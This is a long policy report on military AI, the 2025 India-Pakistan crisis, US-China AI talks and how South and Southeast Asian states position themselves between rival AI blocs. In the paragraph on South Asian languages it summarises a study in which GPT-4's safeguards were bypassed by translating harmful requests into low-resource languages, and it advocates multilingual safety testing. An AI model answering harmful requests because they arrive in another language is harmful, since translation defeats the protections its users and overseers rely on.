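The radar-hunting drones are the closest thing in this war to a documented autonomous weapon. India reportedly used two Israeli types, the Harpy and the newer Harop. The Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, can search an area for radar signals and dive on a radar it detects without a person choosing that particular target.

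The fake clips showed Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. Military officers have other sources of information, so a clip would probably not fool them for long. The public is easier to fool, and a government whose voters believe the enemy has surrendered may find it harder to stop fighting.

### Which US-China measures would have helped?

| Step in 2025 | Effect of a US-China measure |
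|---|---|
| The killings at Pahalgam | None |
| India's first strikes | None, because leaders chose them and humans were plainly involved |
| The air battle of 7 May | Only if China had earlier agreed to sell Pakistan less capable missiles |
| Drone attacks that Pakistan denied | None, since neither power could make Pakistan admit to them |
| American alarm on 9 May | Some, if Washington and Beijing had compared what they knew |
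| Strikes on air bases | None |
| The unanswered call of 10 May | None |

On 9 May Washington feared a sharp escalation and had to judge what Pakistan was preparing. Beijing, with its close ties to Pakistan's armed forces, might have known more. With a trusted line, they could have compared information and pressed both sides at the same time, Washington in New Delhi and Beijing in Islamabad. But an ordinary phone call would have been enough for that, without an agreement on AI. India would also have resented China's involvement.

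A Chinese limit on missile sales would have changed the air battle, though perhaps not for the better. Pakistan would have been weaker on the first night and might have used its ballistic missiles sooner. India also buys arms from Russia, France and Israel, so a limit observed only by the United States and China would have mainly restricted Pakistan.

AI agreements would matter more in a crisis that began with a technical failure. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India admitted the accident two days later. If a similar accident had happened on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had minutes to decide what it meant. India and Pakistan need to warn each other of such accidents directly, because a line between Washington and Beijing would be too roundabout.

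China could also help directly as a supplier of weapons. Suppose an air-defence program it sold to Pakistan sometimes mistook airliners for missiles. If Chinese engineers found the fault and promptly warned Pakistan's air force, they could prevent an airliner from being shot down. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects might help them find such faults earlier if it covered weapons as well as commercial models, but neither government has proposed that.

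The next crisis may leave less time for any of this. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects it to begin where the last one ended. India's top military officer has said there was considerable room for conventional operations below the nuclear threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), while Pakistan believes that its deterrent held. If both countries think boldness worked, they may take greater risks next time. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* warns that the choice of targets in 2025 set precedents for both militaries.

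### Where India and Pakistan stand on military AI

In 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and it still wants a binding treaty. India prefers voluntary rules under the existing laws of war. But Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, finds that neither country has shown any support for letting machines decide on nuclear use.

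| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Resists a ban | Wants a binding one |
| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Against | In favour |
| The Hague summit on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse its text | Endorsed its text |
| American declaration on military AI | Has not endorsed it | Has not endorsed it |
| Domestic arrangements | Defence AI Council since 2019; guidelines for trustworthy military AI, 2024 | Air force AI centre since 2020; no comparable public guidelines |

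These positions suit each country's interests. Pakistan has less money and would gain from a ban that also restrained a richer neighbour. India has to think about China, so it has little wish to give up weapons that Beijing might keep. Both governments are adopting the technology quickly. In February 2026 Pakistan's air force flew crewed aircraft alongside strike drones in an exercise called Golden Eagle. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that India's army said in 2025 that it expected to have a military language model within six months and that its AI tools were meant for all the country's borders.

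India's published guidelines call for AI that is reliable, safe and transparent, but leave most of the hard questions to commanders. For example, they don't specify how much time an officer must be given to reject a recommended target.

India and Pakistan both belong to the UN weapons convention whose members agreed in November 2026 to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). A regional deal looks less likely. The same month, a UN committee voted 180 to 2 for a Pakistani-sponsored resolution on regional control of conventional arms, with only India and Israel opposed (The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026)). India objected that arms control is a global matter (Mishra's *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (2026)). The resolution did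 not concern AI, but India could make the same objection to any AI rule that covered South Asia and left out China.

### The agreements they already have

India and Pakistan have made several modest agreements that survived later crises.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities, 1988 | No attacks on each other's listed facilities; an exchange of lists every 1 January | Air bases and command posts that also have nuclear roles |
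| Missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles and drones |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that could affect the other country | Accidents with conventional weapons, such as the BrahMos launch |

India and Pakistan kept their pledge not to attack each other's nuclear facilities in May 2025, and they exchanged their lists of those facilities as usual on 1 January 2026. Their restraint in May is the best evidence that they can keep a narrow promise while fighting, though they may not have wanted to attack those sites anyway, since radiation could drift back across the border. The missile-test agreement looks dated because it covers only tests and leaves out cruise missiles and drones, which were used heavily in 2025.

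Khan proposes four additions for AI. The two governments could declare that humans will keep control of nuclear launch, and set up a dedicated line for drone incidents. They could agree informally not to hack systems close to nuclear command. Each could also order its air-defence crews to pause and get a second confirmation before widening their list of targets during an unclear alert. The last may be the most practical because it needs no agreement, but a commander who expects a real attack in two minutes may not want to wait.

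Either government could lie over a drone hotline. During the drone attacks of May 2025, Pakistan's military denied that it had launched any, and it would presumably have said the same over the hotline. The hotline would help with real accidents, such as a border patrol drone losing its signal and drifting across the border, because the sender would want the other side to know the truth.

Pakistani writers have made similar proposals. Mirza (2025), an academic paper, argues for confidence-building measures on military AI but blames India for leading the arms race. Hussain, in *South Asia's AI arms race*, wants bilateral talks on AI in command systems. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, said that India should take reciprocal steps to reduce nuclear risk, according to Dawn's *CJCSC Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction* (2025).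 He was speaking at a conference on nuclear deterrence and new technology on 22 April 2025, the day of the attack at Pahalgam.

India has reason to be wary of agreements that make a crisis safer. It thinks Pakistan uses the fear of nuclear war to shield militants, and such agreements might strengthen that protection. The New Indian Express' *India slams Pakistan at UN* (2026) reports that in October India said nuclear weapons must not be "routine instruments of statecraft". Sudarshan Shrikhande (2026), a retired Indian admiral, doubts that technical measures can do much by themselves. He calls them "relatively fragile guardrails" and thinks political motives matter far more. The way the 2025 crisis began supports his view, but the pledge on nuclear facilities still held during it.

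### China and India in 2026

Xi Jinping flew to New Delhi on 12 September 2026 for a summit of BRICS, a group of 11 large emerging economies. It was his first visit to India since 2019 (Trivedi, 2026, *Xi Jinping arrives in Delhi for BRICS Summit*). In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in the Galwan valley, killing at least 20 Indians and four Chinese. The two armies agreed on patrols in October 2024, and relations have slowly improved since.

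Xi and Modi held separate talks that day. Open Magazine's *Modi–Xi Talks* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to deepen cooperation and that Modi thanked China for its support while India chaired BRICS. Chinese experts described the meeting as the start of a new phase of confidence-building, according to *New Delhi Summit provides clear guidance for higher-quality greater BRICS co-op* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. Indian officials are likely to be more cautious while tens of thousands of troops remain near the border.

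*Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op* (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026) lists AI among five fields in which Xi proposed new projects for BRICS as a whole before China takes the chair in 2027. The others include digital industry and training, so the emphasis was on economic development. Experts quoted in *Xi Pitches Tech-Driven BRICS Agenda, Experts Question China’s Larger Vision* (Mathew, 2026) wanted to examine the proposals more closely. Even a BRICS rule on AI safety would not cover Pakistan or the four smaller states considered here, because none of them is a member.

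China and India are not publicly known to have their own dialogue on AI risks. One subject they could discuss is a 1996 agreement that forbids their troops to open fire near the line that divides them, which is why their soldiers at Galwan fought with clubs and stones. The agreement was not written with armed drones in mind, and a machine that could shoot on its own would threaten the ban on opening fire, which is the most useful rule on that border.

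One incident suggests that a simple warning can help prevent a clash on the China-India border. In December 2017 an Indian drone crashed on the Chinese side near Sikkim. India said that its operators had lost control because of a technical fault and had immediately alerted Chinese border guards so they could find the drone. China complained, but no fighting followed. The two armies could agree in writing to give such warnings without settling the border dispute.

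A nuclear promise would be harder. China has avoided nuclear talks with India, partly because they might imply that it accepts India as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would hesitate to make Pakistan a promise that China had not also made. The US-China talks could ease this problem if they produced a detailed public text on human control. India and Pakistan could then each adopt the text in their own declarations, without negotiating with China or each other.

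### Nepal, Bhutan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

The smaller states have no nuclear weapons and no dispute that could start a major war, but they have neighbours with both. Daversin, writing for an institute in Dhaka, says in *Conflict Prevention in South Asia* that the fighting of 2025 brought the region to the brink of a wider conflict. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could send fallout and refugees into nearby countries and ruin harvests much farther away. Anything that makes such a war less likely matters more to all four smaller states than any rule about their own technology.

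India, Pakistan and their smaller neighbours differ in their everyday exposure to AI. Most of the evidence below concerns elections, policing and trade, and little of it covers how AI might affect these countries in a war.

**Bangladesh** has the most military technology of the four. It flies Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, and in December 2024 Indian newspapers reported that it was using them near the Indian border, which led Indian forces to watch more closely. In January 2026 it agreed with a Chinese state company to make drones in Bangladesh. Neither India nor Bangladesh wants a war, but relations have been poor since Sheikh Hasina, then Bangladesh's prime minister, fled to India in August 2024. The two countries have no public agreement on what to do when a drone strays across the border.

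Bangladeshi governments have also bought equipment for monitoring phones and internet traffic. The Tech Global Institute, a research group, estimated that the country spent about $190 million on surveillance technology and spyware between 2015 and 2025. AI makes such systems more powerful because it can search far more conversations than police have time to listen to. A US-China agreement on safe models would not protect Bangladeshi journalists from surveillance by their own government.

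On the day of the January 2024 election, fake videos showed two independent candidates withdrawing. One of the candidates won anyway, so the effect on voters may have been small. But the videos were cheap to make, and a convincing fake about an attack on a temple or mosque could do more harm.

**Nepal** lies between India and China, and police in Kathmandu use Chinese-made cameras to watch districts where Tibetan refugees live. The refugees fear that this surveillance benefits Beijing. Nepal also struggles to govern foreign technology. In September 2025 it blocked 26 social media platforms whose owners had not registered with the government. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested. Police killed 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next. Nepal couldn't get these companies to register, so it has little chance of persuading an AI developer to change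 a model.

**Bhutan**, with fewer than a million people, depends on India for much of its defence and has an unsettled border with China. In 2017 Indian and Chinese troops faced each other for 73 days at Doklam, a plateau that both Bhutan and China claim. Surveillance drones now help both armies watch such places, but they also make accidents there more likely. Bhutan has no formal diplomatic relations with the United States or China, so neither has an embassy in Thimphu, the capital, that could pass on a warning the two had exchanged about an AI incident affecting Bhutan.

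**Sri Lanka** is exposed mainly at sea and online. Chinese research ships have called at its ports, and India objects because maps of the seabed can help submarines. Sri Lanka banned visits by foreign research ships for the whole of 2024, which let it avoid choosing between India and China. Imported AI could bring problems like those the country had with Facebook. During anti-Muslim riots in 2018, Facebook had too few moderators who could read Sinhala, the majority language, and failed to stop posts that encouraged violence. Facebook apologised two years later.

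The same failure could happen with today's language models. Developers train and test them mostly in English and Chinese, and safeguards that work in those languages may be weaker in Nepali, Sinhala or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer many more harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on newer models. If American and Chinese developers agreed to run their safety tests in South Asian languages and published the results, all four countries would benefit without building a model themselves.

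They have few ways to ask for this. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which includes all four as well as India and Pakistan, has not held a summit since 2014 because those two are in dispute. Its charter also bars discussion of disputes between members. Each of the four therefore has to approach Washington, Beijing or New Delhi alone, usually while asking the same government for loans, trade or electricity.

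## Must Southeast Asian and other states choose a side, and can they shape the outcome?

Washington has warned other governments against belonging to both its AI bloc and China's, but by early December 2026 it had not publicly expelled any that did. An AI bloc is a group of states tied to one power by shared AI supply chains, standards or membership of an organisation that power leads. The competition is easiest to see in Southeast Asia. All 11 states there belong to the regional association ASEAN, but two have joined the American bloc, seven have joined the Chinese one and the others appear on neither membership list.

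### What each bloc asks and offers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and ports. In the founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, members endorse economic security and the spread of "trusted technology". Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, counts 24 members by June 2026, with the European Union as one. They include Singapore and the Philippines from Southeast Asia, as well as Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain and several Gulf and Latin American states. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He defends the group but notes complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

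Safety is not Pax Silica's main concern. In June, 35 governments endorsed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

A smaller group went further on 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration sets out a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, and covers ports, power networks and digital platforms as well as chips. The signatories agreed to enforce their own protective policies more strongly and proposed five working groups,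 according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration doesn't name China, but it criticises economic coercion and "non-market" practices, which Washington regularly accuses Beijing of.

The American money is less certain than the announcements suggest. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, with up to $50 million available and eight days to apply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet, but its distinction between intended and actual spending matters to any government deciding what membership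 is worth.

China's bloc is a formal international organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. The ministry's account lists no specific duties for members, such as limiting their models or promising to buy Chinese technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the new body some standing before it began work.

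Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed that day, along with Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa. Vietnam and Brunei followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Xinhua reported that China was the first country to ratify it. Washington was therefore already warning countries about WAICO while it was still being set up.

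Beijing's offers to poorer countries include 5,000 training places over five years, AI "application cooperation centres" in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and wider access to Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system. If China divided the places equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That would help a small ministry in Laos but make little difference to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people.

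| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Members | 24 in June 2026, counting the EU | 38 founding members in November 2026 |
| Form | Non-binding declarations | Treaty organisation in Shanghai, not yet fully running |
| What members take on | Shared aims; the San Francisco signatories also promise to protect sensitive technology | Cooperation on AI and its governance |
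| What they hope to get | Investment, factories and a place in the chip supply chain | Training, cheaper technology and a say in standards |

Pax Silica and WAICO have little to do with the dangers that the US and China discuss with each other. Neither has announced that its members have a right to be told if a model escapes its developer.

Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* that WAICO does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. Training is one likely route, since officials who learn on Chinese software may later write purchasing rules that suit it. Hao (2026) suggests in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* that Asian companies could pay less to adopt AI if the organisation supported compatible standards. WAICO could have both effects, because a standard that lowers costs can also tie its users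 to one supplier.

### The American warning and Kazakhstan's two memberships

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to tell more than a dozen countries to pick a side. Those that joined China's framework would lose their place in Pax Silica, according to a summary in Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports.

By late October Washington was making the warning openly. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the State Department said countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision. Because of the word "substantively", a government that signs China's agreement but then does little might still qualify as a trusted partner.

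Kazakhstan is the test case because it belongs to both groups. Its AI minister joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The country has minerals and cheap electricity, and this year it signed a data-centre deal involving Nvidia and worth up to $10 billion. Chinese companies are also investing heavily there. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told AsiaOne that the country was in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did 13 other members on Starr's list, including the Philippines and the EU, so its absence is weak evidence that it was punished.

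Washington has therefore delivered the message but has not publicly carried out the threat. Whether the threat works depends on how likely other governments think it is. Suppose a country already in Pax Silica values its membership at A and would value membership of WAICO at B, and that p is the chance of expulsion if it joins both. It gains by joining both if

B > p × A.

Suppose membership in Pax Silica is worth 10 to a country and membership in WAICO is worth 2. The country should join both only if the chance that Pax Silica will expel it for doing so is below 20 percent. This hypothetical calculation leaves out subtler penalties, such as a slow answer to a request for chips. But it explains why Singapore, which has a lot to lose, has been more careful than Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan matters to Washington because the longer it keeps both memberships, the less likely other governments will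 think expulsion is.

### How five Southeast Asian countries have placed themselves

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in September that ASEAN has no position on either bloc, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Each country has chosen for itself. The last column of the table below shows where the American chip rule, issued the day after the San Francisco signing, requires extra licences.

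| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Extra US chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Member; signed the San Francisco Declaration | Invited, considering it | Yes |
| Philippines | Member; planned site of a large technology hub | Not on the known lists | Not named |
| Malaysia | No | Founding member | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Founding member | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | Signed two weeks after the first group | Not named |
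| Thailand | No | Not on the known lists | Yes |

Singapore had joined the American bloc and Vietnam the Chinese one, but Washington seems to have put both on the list because it thought chips might leak there. Choosing a side may therefore not get a government easier access to chips.

**Singapore** has the closest ties to American technology of the five, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Yet in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, that it had built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Teo said that Singapore cares about whether AI systems can work together, since rival standards would burden its companies. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told reporters that joining WAICO could give the country more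 say over standards if the organisation proved substantial and independent. That will be hard to judge before WAICO is running, so Singapore has a good reason to wait.

**Malaysia** is outside Pax Silica but is a major part of the supply chain that Pax Silica is meant to protect. It ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware, according to an International Monetary Fund report that Starr cites. Its southern state of Johor now has many data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance each announced investments of more than $2 billion in the country. A Chinese deal caused trouble for Malaysia in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after American officials had noticed it. Two months later Malaysia began to require permits for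 exporting American AI chips.

**Indonesia** argues most openly for belonging to both groups. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, according to AsiaOne. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister who signed the WAICO agreement, called the two groups "not necessarily at odds". Indonesia has nickel and copper that both powers want, which makes it easier to take this position. The two powers' supply chains also mix in Indonesia's telecoms industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was a Shanghai AI company. The arrangement was legal then, but Washington's new rule is meant to expose deals of this kind.

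**Vietnam** joined China's organisation with less ceremony than Indonesia did. The acting head of its embassy in Beijing signed, while Brunei sent a minister to the same event. That may have been for convenience, but a low-key signing suits a country that trades heavily with both the United States and China and disputes territory with China. Vietnam agreed with Nvidia in December 2024 to set up an AI research centre, and Chinese firms have won contracts for its 5G networks. It is also writing its own rules, and its parliament passed an AI law in December 2025.

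**The Philippines**, an American treaty ally, has aligned most closely with Washington. It plans an "economic security zone" for AI and manufacturing, which Helberg lists among Pax Silica's practical projects in IANS's *AI security* (2026). *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the site would cover about 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it. Choosing a side can therefore bring data centres that many citizens oppose.

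Low prices draw users to Chinese models whatever agreements their governments sign. García Herrero reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash charges $0.14 for a million tokens (pieces of text) of input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 charges $5. At those prices, a company that sent a billion tokens a month would pay $140 to DeepSeek or $5,000 to OpenAI. The two models differ in ability, but a shop in Surabaya that wants to answer customers' questions may not need the better one. If the model is open-weight, the shop can also keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. It would probably still want American chips to run the model. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain has combined Chinese and American technology on a larger scale. It has built a platform on a Chinese open model and has a deal with Nvidia.

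### Military AI and the South China Sea

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2025, agreeing to share knowledge and good practice on its responsible use in defence. The statement gives officers from rival claimants a reason to discuss the subject, but it does not ban any weapon or set a rule for encounters at sea. Singapore had already published its own principles, saying in 2021 that its defence AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Neither the ASEAN statement nor Singapore's principles bind China or the United States.

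The region's most dangerous place is the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan. Most clashes there involve Chinese coast guard ships and smaller boats rather than navies. In June 2024, Chinese crews armed with knives and axes boarded Philippine boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In August 2025, a Chinese warship hit a Chinese coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal while both chased a Philippine vessel. The United States was not involved in either clash, but it has promised to defend Philippine public vessels, including coast guard ships, from armed attack.

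More uncrewed vessels are now entering these waters. The United States has given the Philippines small uncrewed boats, and Philippine and Indonesian fishermen have pulled up underwater drones that seemed to be Chinese. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. The dispute ended quietly because nobody had died and both governments knew who owned the drone. If an uncrewed boat rammed another boat after its software misread a turn, the collision would be harder to explain, especially if the owner denied that anyone was controlling the boat.

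US-China restraint would help the region mainly by keeping such a clash from escalating. If either government believed the other's explanation, the two navies would be less likely to join in. The Shenzhen understanding would also apply at that stage, since Bessent describes it as requiring that a human be involved before any major operation starts. It would do little to prevent the first collision, because ramming and firing water cannon are not major operations and people usually order them anyway.

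Manila also has to consider what Washington might give up to protect its talks with Beijing. If the United States stopped patrols or withheld uncrewed boats, Chinese ships could push harder at the shoals with less risk of a response. The Philippines would then face less danger from a great-power war but more from the coast guard vessels it meets every week. Vietnam has no American defence treaty, so it has less protection to lose. It would also gain less from a US-China warning line, since Washington has no commitment to respond if Chinese crews beat Vietnamese fishermen, as they reportedly did near the Paracel Islands in September 2024.

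Direct arrangements with China have probably done more so far. In July 2024 the Philippines and China reached an understanding on Philippine supply trips to a grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal, and the trips have since been much calmer. A hotline between their foreign ministries had failed the year before, when Philippine officials could not reach the Chinese side for hours during a water-cannon incident. ASEAN and China also agreed in 2016 that the Pacific navies' voluntary code for unplanned encounters would apply in the South China Sea. The code covers warships, and extending it to coast guards and uncrewed craft would protect Southeast Asian crews from the vessels they actually meet. ASEAN states could ask for this in their long negotiation with China over a code of conduct, without waiting for the United States.

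### Calm at the top, pressure below

Two powers that have agreed not to fight each other directly still want to win, and they can compete in third countries with less risk. A new US tariff on China may prompt China to limit rare earth exports, but a warning to Kazakhstan or an offer to Laos is much safer. On this argument, dialogue shifts the rivalry onto other countries instead of reducing it. García Herrero's fear of two rival groups of countries rests on much the same idea.

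Supporters of dialogue answer that tension forces countries to choose. When Washington and Beijing expect a crisis, each treats a neutral country's data centre or port as a possible asset of the other side. If they expect to keep talking, a Malaysian contract with Huawei looks more like ordinary business. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in AsiaOne, says Washington already has a strong network of allies while Beijing has to court new partners, which gives power to what he calls "swing countries". These countries benefit from some rivalry, because both sides then bid for them, but not when the rivalry is so intense that accepting one bid means losing the other.

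Events after the September summit fit the first argument better, since improved relations between the US and China evidently did not ease the pressure on other countries. In the two months after Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue, Washington openly told partners that they could not be in both groups, signed the San Francisco Declaration and tightened chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries. Over the same period, China ratified the WAICO agreement and invited more members. Its *Science and Technology Daily* attacked the American pact as "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

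But the talks probably did not cause the American pressure. Reuters reported the American plan in August, a month before the summit, and US officials had been worrying about chips in Malaysia for more than a year. The campaign might have been harsher without the truce. China also puts pressure on other countries. In April 2025 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against those that made trade deals with Washington at China's expense.

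Smaller states also kept more freedom than the warnings implied. Singapore signed the American pact in November without publicly turning down China's invitation, and Indonesia's officials still talked of joining both. This evidence covers only ten weeks, and the expulsion of Kazakhstan would immediately change the conclusion. So far, the two powers have kept pressing other countries despite their dialogue, but those countries can still avoid choosing a side.

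### What countries outside the talks can do

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice if they act together. Some forms of joint action are much cheaper than others, and few need both the United States and China to agree.

| What outsiders can try | Main backers | Results so far | Washington and Beijing |
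|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Singapore, Britain, Japan and others; ASEAN has its own network | Shared tests of models in several languages | US in the wider network, China outside it |
| Notice of AI incidents | Britain, through its proposed compact | None | Neither has offered it |
| Hosting talks | Singapore, Malaysia, Switzerland, India | Meetings, and mild shared texts | Both attend |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Most UN members | A 40-member panel and a first Dialogue | China in favour, US against |
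| G20 and Manchester Compact | Britain | A proposal | Neither had publicly accepted it by early December |

Building a frontier model together would cost ASEAN's members billions of dollars and put them in competition with companies that are years ahead. Testing other people's models is far cheaper. A server with eight advanced chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2025 and can run many large open-weight models. If each of ten governments paid for one server and a few engineers, they could share the results instead of all repeating the same tests.

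Singapore has already done some of this work. In 2025 it published results from a trial in which an international network of AI safety institutes tested models in ten languages, including Malay. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Asian testers can find faults of this sort that developers in California or Hangzhou may miss. Malaysia announced an ASEAN AI Safety Network in October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025). It could help all 11 members, since it tests for faults, which does not require them to agree about China. No joint ASEAN test of a frontier model is publicly known yet.

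Testing works less well for closed models, because the developer decides who gets access. A company can ignore a request from Laos, but it would find it harder to refuse a joint request from Southeast Asian countries, which together have nearly 700 million people, if they allowed public hospitals to buy only tested models.

### Asking to be told

The US-China incident channel, as the two governments have described it, carries warnings only between them. Other countries could ask for a simple addition requiring a government that sends or receives a warning to also tell any country whose systems are in danger.

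The convention on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl is a good precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing in public until 28 April, by which time a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted a convention requiring any country that has a nuclear accident to notify others that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it within days. It did not require them to reveal how their reactors worked.

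An AI version would be harder to write. A model loose on the internet could reach any country, unlike radiation, which follows the wind, so the duty might mean notifying nearly every country. A public warning could also show criminals which flaw to use before anyone had fixed it. The two powers could limit this risk by first notifying only named security agencies and publishing an account later. Singapore would be a natural contact for Southeast Asia because it has the staff and good relations with both sides. No Southeast Asian government is publicly known to have made such a request, though governments would lose nothing by asking before the two powers settle how the channel works.

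### What a host gains

Southeast Asian countries already host US-China diplomacy. Bessent and He Lifeng worked out much of the 2025 trade truce in Kuala Lumpur, days before Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan. The American and Chinese defence ministers also met in Kuala Lumpur that week, during a gathering of ASEAN defence ministers and their counterparts from partner countries. Singapore's annual Shangri-La Dialogue has served the same purpose for years.

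A host can speak to both delegations and may hear about a problem early, but it has no say in what they decide. Malaysia's role in the truce did not protect it from the chip rule a year later. A host gains more when it also writes the text, as India did at its AI summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there on making AI widely useful and trustworthy, but getting both powers to endorse it meant requiring almost nothing of them. Singapore or Malaysia might do better with a narrower subject, such as how to report an AI agent that has broken into a foreign computer. Both powers have an interest in that, and Australia's trouble over its Medicare portal shows why third countries do too.

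### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two new bodies give every country a place in discussions of AI. The scientific panel has 40 members who serve as individuals and must summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue lets governments discuss that evidence, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The General Assembly restricted both to civilian AI, so neither can consider military uses such as drones in the South China Sea.

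Washington opposes the arrangement. When the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against. American officials called the panel an overreach, but two American academics sit on it, as do two Chinese experts and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. China supports the UN's role, and gives up little by doing so while the UN bodies have no power to inspect Chinese companies.

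The panel could still be useful to governments that cannot test models themselves. A minister in Dhaka or Hanoi who wants to know how dangerous a Chinese open-weight model is has to rely on either American testers or the developer. A shared scientific account would give the minister a third source, provided that the panel gets access to the strongest systems and writes clearly about individual models. It has no authority to demand either. The Dialogue lets nearly 200 governments speak, but the United States and China, whose companies matter most, are free to ignore what the others say.

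### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 has the opposite problem, since it includes both powers but only one Southeast Asian country, Indonesia. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and has asked the group not to govern AI. Britain, which takes over in 2027, wants nearly the reverse.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) said Britain would use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British law on AI, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). That order weakens his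 negotiating position, because other governments may ask why they should accept checks that Britain has not yet imposed at home.

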